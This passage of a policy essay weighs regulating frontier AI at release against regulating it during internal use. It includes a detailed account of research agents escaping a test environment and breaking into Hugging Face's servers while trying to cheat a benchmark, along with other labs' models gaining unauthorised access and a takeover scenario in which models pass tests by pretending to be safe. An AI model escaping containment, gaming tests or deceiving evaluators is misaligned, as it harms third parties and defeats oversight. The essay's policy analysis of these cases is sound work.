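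The public learns much less about internal use than about release. The quarterly summaries are confidential and contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. But Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check the internal-use summaries in either state. The Carnegie report lists incident reporting and the prospect of fully automated AI research among the matters California still has to address.

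New York's act is further limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A company could avoid the act's requirements for a model by keeping it out of its New York office.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would treat internal use differently. It would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as "scheming behavior" and loss of control, both of which can arise in a system that has no customers. Anyone developing such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce would have to take part and hand over materials on request. The penalty for refusing would be a ban on deployment, but the bill counts only access outside the developer's custody as deployment.

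The sponsors wrote a rule about development but enforced it with a rule about release, so a company that used its model only internally could break the duty to take part without losing anything. It might also argue that the duty did not apply because a research tool is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", though Kwon and Casper think the phrase arguably covers research automation.

### One model over eight weeks

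Suppose an American laboratory with revenue of $5 billion has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. It has trained a model from scratch with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has no plans to offer it to customers. On 4 January 2027, when SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Commission's new powers will all be in force, ten researchers in San Francisco begin testing it. By the end of February, the whole company uses it every day.

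| Week | What happens | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten researchers give it problems with known answers | Excluded as testing | The company's framework applies, but the model is not yet in use | Does not apply |
| 3 | The same ten use it to write code for the next model | Probably does not apply, since nobody in the Union uses it | Risk assessments belong in the next quarterly summary; "extensive" is arguable | Does not apply |
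| 5 | 400 engineers in all three offices have it | The case for coverage begins, through own use in Dublin | "Extensive" is the natural reading | The act now applies, with the same duties as in California |
| 6 | It may start training runs without asking | If the Act applies, new permissions may require reassessment | Depends on the company's own criteria for a changed model | As in California |
| 8 | All staff use it daily | As in week 5 | "Extensive" on any reading | As in California |

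The entry for week 3 in Europe is less certain than it looks. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems outside the Union if people use their output inside it, so code that the model wrote in San Francisco could bring the system within the Act once engineers in Dublin ran it. But that provision covers systems, so the Commission would still have to rely on the integration rule to impose the duties for models, and the company would argue that it had put nothing into service in the Union.

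If Congress had passed the federal bill, the Department of Energy could have asked for the weights at any time during the eight weeks, provided it knew about the model, but the ban on deployment would not have applied during that period.

Under the state laws, the duty to review assessments depends on a decision to use the model extensively, but nobody in this company makes one. A manager adds one team, then another manager adds three, and by week 8 everyone has access. The company could truthfully say that no single step was the decision. The reports also come late. If the company files its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the states first learn of the model on 31 March, almost five weeks after the last employee got access. By then, code the model wrote in week 3 may already have been used in training its successor.

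The biggest change in risk probably comes in week 6, when the model gains the power to start training runs, although the number of users does not change that week. Of the rules in the table, only the European code lists additional tools as a reason to update a report, and it applies only if the company has signed it and the Act covers the model.

### Proposals for earlier reporting

Legislators could avoid the word "extensively" by tying duties to what a model does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the organisation relies on the model for consequential work, whether the model has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. In the example, the duties would begin in week 3, when ten people start to depend on the model's code. But officials would have to trust the company's description of the work.

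A rule that applied once a company had used a set amount of computing power to run a model would be easier to check. It would cover ten researchers who run a model around the clock but not a hundred who each try it once. However, it would also count harmless bulk work, such as summarising old documents, and could miss a short run in which the model had dangerous permissions.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a single report format that would satisfy the requirements of California, New York and the European code. A company would write a report whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and would have to argue in it that the use was safe. Reports could generally cover only the most capable or highest-risk internal model, and details about insider threats would go to regulators in confidence. A company that followed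 this guide would report in week 3, and might report again in week 6 if it judged that the new permissions made the model substantially riskier. The format removes duplicate paperwork and moves the safety argument to the start of internal use, but it does not give officials a way to check what the company reports.

Kwon and Casper propose that companies keep auditable records of changes to their models, give regulators the underlying test data, and let inspectors in periodically. If a company does not comply, one option they consider is to stop it from releasing models until its internal use does. That would be a serious threat to a laboratory that depends on subscription revenue, but it would have little effect on a trading firm that trains models only for itself. For such a firm, regulators would need one of the other options Kwon and Casper consider, such as fines that rise with revenue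 or personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe what an internal model can do.

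## The argument for regulating release alone

Officials find internal use hard to define and harder to observe, and some people conclude that they should leave laboratories alone. On this view, a company's duties should start when it releases a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can do serious harm to outsiders only if outsiders have access to it.
2. Release is an event that anyone can see, while laboratory work is not.
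3. Rules on research cost more in lost knowledge than they save in prevented harm.
4. Legal duties should therefore begin at release.

Few people state all four steps together, but most of the steps have a known defender. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the claim about research in October 2023, when he told the Financial Times that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), drew the conclusion in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded a16z conversation. He urged legislators to let researchers innovate and to regulate once "there's actually a product that hits the market".

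Kwon and Casper accept the argument's premise about visibility but not its conclusion. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, they observe that rules concentrate on external use, which is "more visible and subject to outside scrutiny", and they want more oversight of internal use. Defenders of the argument also say in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an a16z podcast episode from January 2026, that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon obsolete.

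The claim about access is usually an assumption. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) relies on it without stating it. Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, lists fraud, civil rights violations and nonconsensual intimate imagery as the harms the law should address. Each of these involves a person using a model against someone else.

These defenders agree about research but not about release. Perault wants the law to punish people who misuse AI, and thinks existing law mostly does so already. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) reported LeCun saying that he generally preferred to regulate "a particular application rather than a technology". Only Appenzeller's version clearly puts duties on a developer at release. A release law could require a company to test its model before opening an API, while a law on use would apply only after a customer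 had committed fraud, and would punish the customer.

### Finished products and free research

Product-safety law is the best precedent for the argument. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before they sell these products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, and that it would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

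A car maker can crash a prototype with no brakes on a test track without harming anyone outside it. The law regulates the car when it is about to reach buyers who cannot inspect it themselves. By then, regulators also have a finished car to test, and they can learn much more from it than from a design.

Perault makes a similar argument from the history of computing. He writes that American law left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and their users responsible for how they used those protocols. The law also punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but has no separate rules on how to make hammers.

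Rules on development also tend to set thresholds for training compute, and Appenzeller calls any fixed threshold "a time bomb". By his figures, AI chips became about 1,000 times faster in ten years. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need ten in a decade, and a law meant for the largest laboratories would apply to hobbyists.

He also describes start-ups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal experience. Google could hand an impact report to its lawyers, but having to produce one would slow such a start-up substantially.

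A defender of free research can add that regulators depend on it too. Nobody knows how dangerous a new kind of model is until somebody builds and tests it, and the developer may have to switch off the safeguards to test its full abilities. If the law made such work difficult, officials would be worse at recognising dangerous models. A release law would let a laboratory research whatever it liked, provided it dealt with the dangers it found before releasing the model.

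This is a good argument as long as nobody outside the laboratory is at risk before release. A medical device can hurt patients in a clinical trial before it goes on sale, so regulators commonly supervise the trial as well as the sale. Whether AI development is more like a crash test or a clinical trial depends on whether an unreleased model can hurt anybody outside the company.

### Three kinds of harm before release

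METR's essay describes three ways a model could cause harm without being publicly released, the most familiar of which is theft. A company that closes an API or stops using a model internally ends the risk from that use, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, adds that a foreign government could steal a model more capable than any that American defenders have.

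Theft fits the release-only argument's claim about access, since the thief is an outsider who has gained access to the model. But most laws do not count theft as release, so a duty that begins at release would not cover it.

Employees might also misuse a model. METR worries that a few people at a laboratory could secretly use a very powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that a test before release would come too late if they already had it. The essay gives no example of this happening. One could also reply that ordinary criminal law covers such misuse, as it covers a bank clerk who steals from customers, but governments also require banks to keep internal controls to prevent theft.

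METR's last category is a model that acts in ways its developer did not intend. The essay warns that AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on a computer) could, even during training, sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company or persuade people to help them. In January 2025 this was a forecast, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked for a real example.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

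An example came eighteen months later, in July 2026, while OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out of the test environment and onto the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers (machines that serve real users) and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, copied some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

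Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that they were trying to cheat on ExploitGym and thought the company might have useful material. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program required more, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

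Two models took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model, and only a small number of staff used it. Agents running on the research model carried out the main break-in.

OpenAI (2026) first described the model, on 21 July, as a "pre-release model". A week later, the company said the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. A law that required tests before release would oblige OpenAI to test the model under the first description but not the second, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word for which was correct.

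OpenAI staff noticed related problems three times before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did | Time until the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the messages | About six weeks |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue | Two weeks |
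| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Shut the service down, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed tests on 7 July | Six days |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI concluded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

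None of this involved an event that a release law would cover. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model, yet an outside company suffered a break-in. The claim that harm to outsiders requires outside access is therefore false, unless the harm was too small to be serious.

The damage was fairly small. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the OpenAI team. One agent altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached the live product. The damage was limited largely because the agents were trying to get test answers. They had reached production credentials and private code at a company that hosts more than a million models and datasets, and agents trying to cause harm could have done far more damage with the same access.

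Similar incidents have occurred at other AI companies. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its own models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported on 6 August that Meta had disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents in cybersecurity tests.

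A further case happened outside the companies, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this time the model's internet access was intentional. Although the institute is an outsider, it had access to the model as an evaluator, and the American state laws exclude such access from their definition of deployment.

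### The commercial model's part

Defenders of the argument can point out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only model, also took part. A release law could have required OpenAI to assess it, and a thorough assessment might have revealed that it would break into other people's systems.

However, the test used a version without the filters that OpenAI applies to its commercial service, and OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. A developer could comply fully with a release law by adding good safeguards to the product and still run the same model without them in its laboratory.

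GPT-5.6 Sol's part was also smaller. Its agents repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out, took a credential from the agents' shared messages, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. This makes it hard to say what they would have done alone. Their involvement shows that released models can be dangerous in the wrong setting, which is a reason to regulate release. But it does not remove the problem of the research model, which did most of the damage.

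### Computer-crime law

Another reply is that breaking into computers is already illegal. If the law punishes companies whose models do this, those companies have a reason to test carefully, and legislators do not need to write special rules for laboratories.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that the American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could apply. One provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could call it reckless to give a capable model hacking tasks, disable its safeguards and leave it even a restricted connection to the outside. Victims can also sue. An executive order from June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

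The difficulty is that this provision requires the access to be done "intentionally", although recklessness is enough for the damage. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, published the opposing view that the statute requires intent and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A civil claim has the same weakness, because it requires a violation of the statute.

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 case in which a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. But Morris had sent his program onto a network of other people's computers, whereas OpenAI gave its models practice targets in an environment it believed was closed. The lawyers also cite a case in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update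 that caused unintended damage, but Porsche, too, had meant to connect to the cars. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when a model chooses the target.

British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly, since Britain's computer-misuse statute dates from 1990. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), and other states asked the company to preserve documents. These investigations may clarify the law, but they began weeks after the break-in.

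Even if the courts adopted the broadest reading of the statute, that reading would not support the release-only argument. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, before they reduce any safeguards, what the risks are, how they will contain the model and who approved the test. A company that followed this advice would change its laboratory procedures because of a legal rule, long before any release. New legislation might then be unnecessary, but only because existing law would already regulate part of development.

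### Secure testing without a licence

A more promising reply is that laboratories need some rules but should not need permission to do research. A university chemist has to store solvents safely and report a fire, but does not need official approval for each experiment. AI laboratories could have similar duties.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, reaches much the same position from the opposite starting point in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*. She thinks OpenAI presented an ordinary failure of control as a demonstration of its models' power. In her account, the company disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another business to harm, with no outside oversight. The technical report, which came out a month later, supports only part of this account. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI's staff had also seen agents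 reach the internet in May and had let a test continue after the June alert.

Klonick would require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine how they contain and test models, meet security standards for internal tests, and pay for harm to third parties. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases where agents act against their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. None of these proposals would require a company to ask permission before training a model.

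Congress may go further. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers report safety incidents and build ways to shut their systems down. It would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, since the failure was in how OpenAI ran its tests.

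A reporting duty might have helped in this case. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell officials whenever an agent left its test environment, it would have owed a report in late May, and officials could have asked what it had fixed before the next round of tests. The duty could still have failed, because it depends on staff recognising a problem when they see it, and on 27 June the on-call staff looked at evidence of the problem and judged that the test could go on. Whether the EU's AI Act imposed such a duty for the research model is disputed, although Herbosch notes that OpenAI did inform the European AI Office.

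These rules are modest, and someone who cares mainly about free research could accept them. But they apply before release, so accepting them means giving up the claim that only release should trigger regulation.

### How visible release really is

The claim about visibility is right about a public API or published weights, but access to the strongest models increasingly starts with selected partners. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, gives security defenders models before the public gets them. The America First Policy Institute describes such programmes as a middle ground between undisclosed and public use. Early customers of Mythos Preview were using it before most people knew it existed.

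The American government can see some of this middle ground. Under the executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give agencies a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers models that a company plans to release, but does not make clear whether agencies may test models still under development. The framework for these reviews is not public. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said "we wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, or if governments were using them. A release to a few partners can therefore be as hard for the public to see as work inside a laboratory.

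The other half of the claim, that laboratory work is hidden, is mostly correct. Outsiders can detect a laboratory accident, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the intruder on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. But two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered did not know until Anthropic investigated, according to Cohen and colleagues. Independent reviewers also depend on what a company lets them see. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July. All three earlier warnings fell outside that period.

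Officials cannot see internal models, but that does not mean they should ignore them. Tax authorities cannot see most people's income either, so they require people to declare it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* agrees with the release-only argument that the dangers of internal models are invisible to the public and to auditors, but concludes that governments need more oversight of them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) likewise wanted more discussion of how to govern internal use, because such governance appeared to be absent. The invisibility of laboratory work would be a good reason to save the expense of monitoring it if the work were harmless, but that assumption is difficult to defend after the summer of 2026.

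Undisclosed models also tend to be the most capable. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of public models. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it listed them by name, and a successor that reportedly finished training later that month was not on the list.

Appenzeller and Perault's proposal to exempt small companies by revenue would widen this gap. Revenue suits their argument because it measures what a company has already sold, but a laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue from its models, however capable they are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the government has no visibility into its work. California's duties on internal use already have this gap because they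 apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

### What rules on research cost

The claim about lost knowledge is hard to test because its defenders offer analogies and business experience rather than measurements. Perault and Appenzeller work for a firm that invests in the start-ups they want to protect, so they have direct knowledge of how a seven-person company copes with paperwork, but also a financial interest in the answer. Neither estimates how much research or how much harm a given rule would prevent.

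The cost also depends on the rule. Having to hire an outside auditor before training could stop a small company from trying at all. But most companies would spend nothing in most years on a rule that they tell the government when one of their AI agents has broken into somebody else's computer. The objections in a16z's material are strongest against compute thresholds, impact assessments and audits, and barely address secure testing.

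The hammer analogy does not help much here, because a hammer cannot cause harm by itself before it leaves the factory. METR suggests research on dangerous pathogens and the development of nuclear technology as closer comparisons. Governments require strong security measures in both fields long before anyone uses the results. Those rules have drawbacks, but the research continues.

Weak security can slow research, just as security rules can. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, shut down ExploitGym and stopped all work on the research model. If the company had fixed the problem in May, it might have lost much less, though this is uncertain because better isolation would also have slowed its experiments.

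Defenders of free research are right that restricting development can get in the way of safety testing. ExploitGym was a safety test, and OpenAI reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. A law against this would have kept the models away from Hugging Face, but it would also have kept everyone from learning how capable they were. METR, the argument's most direct critic, wants laboratories to test for dangerous abilities earlier and more often, so both sides have reason to oppose a rule that makes testing difficult. Release rules can also limit what people learn about AI. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a larger gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand the technology and react to it.

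### A narrower argument

It still makes sense for many duties to begin at release. Fraud, fake intimate images and bad medical advice mostly reach people through products, and these harms grow with the number of users. The comparison with cars and toys holds for them, and a developer has a finished system to test. The events of 2026 do not show that a company should need a licence before it trains a model. OpenAI failed at containing its agents and responding to warnings, and a licensing office that had approved the training run in April might not have prevented any of it.

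The evidence rules out release as the only trigger for regulation. Three duties have to start earlier to work at all: protecting the weights, containing models during tests, and reporting containment failures. Toh (2026) also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center, October) that safeguards have to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

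It is less obvious how much earlier regulation would have to apply. METR's essay recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. OpenAI's research model never reached that stage, because only a few people ever used it. Agents were already getting onto the internet during training runs in May, so a duty tied to internal use would have missed the first warning. A duty to contain models would have to apply from the first training run in which a developer lets a model act on a computer, at least if the model is capable enough to find a way out.

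Such a rule might require Appenzeller's seven-person company to keep a properly isolated set of machines, log what its agents do, and notify someone if an agent gets out. That is a much lighter burden than the impact reports he objects to, but it is still a rule on development and would apply whether or not the company ever released anything.

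## What release controls do inside the laboratory

A government that regulated only release could still change how laboratories work. A release rule may cover a company's own staff as well as its customers. A company may also have to prepare for release while still training the model. But a rule may also keep a model from the public while staff go on using it. The laboratory would then carry on as before, and outsiders would know less about what the model can do.

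### An order that covered the staff

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered to a smaller group with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

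The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Export controls mostly concern things that cross a border, but under American law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer who used Mythos 5 in San Francisco could therefore be receiving an export, whether employed by a customer or by Anthropic.

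Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. The government's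 letter gave no details of its concern, so the public had only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

The White House cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 1 July 2026). Customers had been without them for nearly three weeks.

The effect on Anthropic's internal work in that time is less clear. Foreign employees who relied on either model had to stop or switch to another one. The directive did not bar American employees, and Anthropic did not say in its statement whether they carried on. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay against holding models back from the public, says without giving evidence that the order may have delayed internal use but did not delay development. That judgement fits the America First Policy Institute's account of a successor model that reportedly finished training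 later in June. Development therefore probably continued, with some disruption for foreign researchers.

A longer order could have disrupted a laboratory much more. Greenberg Traurig warns Anthropic's customers about indirect access to a restricted model through internal tools, AI agents and automated systems. A laboratory has the same problem on a larger scale. If its main coding agent runs on the restricted model and anyone on the staff can start it, the company has to check each person's nationality, give foreign staff a weaker agent, or turn the agent off. A few months of this might divide research teams by citizenship.

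This effect comes from the kind of law the government used. Export controls depend on who gets access, regardless of their employer, whereas California's definition of deployment requires a third party to get access. Under a power worded like California's, officials could have suspended all outside access to Fable 5 without affecting any employee. Legislators can therefore word a law so that it doesn't bind the laboratory directly.

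### Duties that start during training

Even if a law is carefully worded to apply only to release, companies still have to prepare beforehand. The EU's AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to placing them on the market, but some begin while a company is still planning that step.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company approves a plan on 1 March to train a model with 120 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens, at a steady rate for 90 days from 1 April. By the usual rule of thumb, training will need 6 × 120 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run will pass the threshold in early June. But the company knows this on 1 March, so its notice is due by 15 March, before training begins and perhaps six months before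 any customer sees the model.

The company does not need permission to train the model, so it can start without waiting for a reply to its notice. It can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The notice has little immediate effect on the laboratory, but officials learn of the model while the company can still change any part of it.

Companies that sign the code of practice take on further obligations. A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and lighter checks at predetermined points throughout the model's life. It might schedule these checks by the amount of training compute used, the stage of development, or the number of people with access. It must also protect the weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them. Signatories promise to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if they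 judge its systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk halfway through training would therefore be committed to stopping or fixing the problem, even though the law behind the code regulates access to a market.

These duties have practical effects on development. A laboratory has to build the tests in advance, reserve computing time to run them, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses most of its own checkpoints, so a company with undemanding criteria could comply without changing its training plans.

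The duties also depend on the company's intentions. If a laboratory gives up on the European market before a training run, it can argue that it does not have to give notice of the model, which raises the same dispute about internal models as in the section on internal use. The Commission has the most influence over training at companies that want European customers and the least at companies whose models are too valuable or too dangerous to sell.

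### How far the public is behind

That last kind of company may be getting more common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer think their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The public already knows some of these models by their results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced by a version of Claude that nobody outside the company could use.

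A release control that blocks outside access but not internal use adds to this gap. How much that matters depends partly on whether companies can use their unreleased models to build better ones. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

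METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

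Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a summary of the findings, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

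Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. The index also measures tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on the messier parts of research. Still, even the lower estimates mean that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and most of the speedup probably came from AI the company was using itself.

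#### Brinton's estimate

A METR chart shows both Anthropic's released models and snapshots of its internal models. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, a post from 24 November 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong, Brinton used the chart to estimate how far the public was behind. From late February to late September, he averaged the daily difference between the AECI score available inside Anthropic and the score available to the public. The result was about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the period in June when customers could not use Fable 5.

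An average gap of 5 points can include large changes, such as 8 points for a hundred days and 2 points for the next hundred. Brinton's period starts when staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview, just as the gap opened, so a longer period might give a smaller average. But the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it might leave out a research model that only a few people ever used, like the one behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate also covers only one company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's gap was larger.

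Judging by the figures, government orders caused only a small part of the gap. The loss of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks raised a seven-month average by less than half a point. Anthropic's own decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the ordinary work of preparing a product both contributed more. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) says this work includes filters, interfaces, arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training in things that customers want but researchers don't, such as designing slides.

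Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology, expects the gap between laboratories' internal models and public ones to widen even without new laws. As progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. If a laboratory's models gain one point a month, a three-month delay leaves the public three points behind, but if they gain two points a month, the gap is six. The delay itself may also grow, because a company close to a large breakthrough gains less from selling its current model and loses research time by preparing it for sale. A mandatory review before release would give companies another reason to hold models back. In the extreme case, a company might stop selling its best models and train them only for its own research.

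### The argument against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the most direct case that such delays are harmful. Its author worries mainly about AI that takes control from humans, either for its own ends or for a small group of people. In a simple scenario, a company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one, uses that one to develop the next, and eventually releases a model strong enough to take over.

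The essay argues that a safety check at release comes too late, even though the disaster happens after release. The useful time to intervene is before the company lets a model do AI research, because that model shapes the goals of its successors. If it is untrustworthy, its successors probably will be too. By the time a successor comes up for release, it may be able to pass the tests by pretending to be safe, or to outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. The company will also be under competitive pressure to release it.

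Delaying public release also prevents independent researchers from studying the strongest models and defenders from using them, and it lets only the company's leaders and perhaps a few officials see how fast the technology is moving. The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

The obvious objection is that delaying a release keeps the model away from people who would use it to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, even if the delay does nothing about takeover. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces such misuse in the short term. It expresses less confidence about the effect over one to five years, because gradual releases let society learn about the risks and give more defenders access to the same tools. This reply is weaker for biology than for computer security, because a software company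 can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can repair human immune systems that quickly.

Another objection to release is that rival laboratories can use a public model for their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field and narrows the leader's advantage. The author thinks this may be the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits are greater. There is also a political argument for delay, which is that a government that has learned to delay releases may later find it easier to delay internal use. The author accepts that this could happen and asks people who support delay for that reason to say so openly.

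Much of the argument depends on how dangerous internal research is compared with public use. Readers who expect AI to keep needing close human direction in research will worry less about the early models, and will think a delay worthwhile if it prevents a few serious cyberattacks. METR's findings make that position harder to defend than it was a year earlier, although an AI that speeds up research is still some way from one that runs it alone.

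### Making companies release a model before it does research

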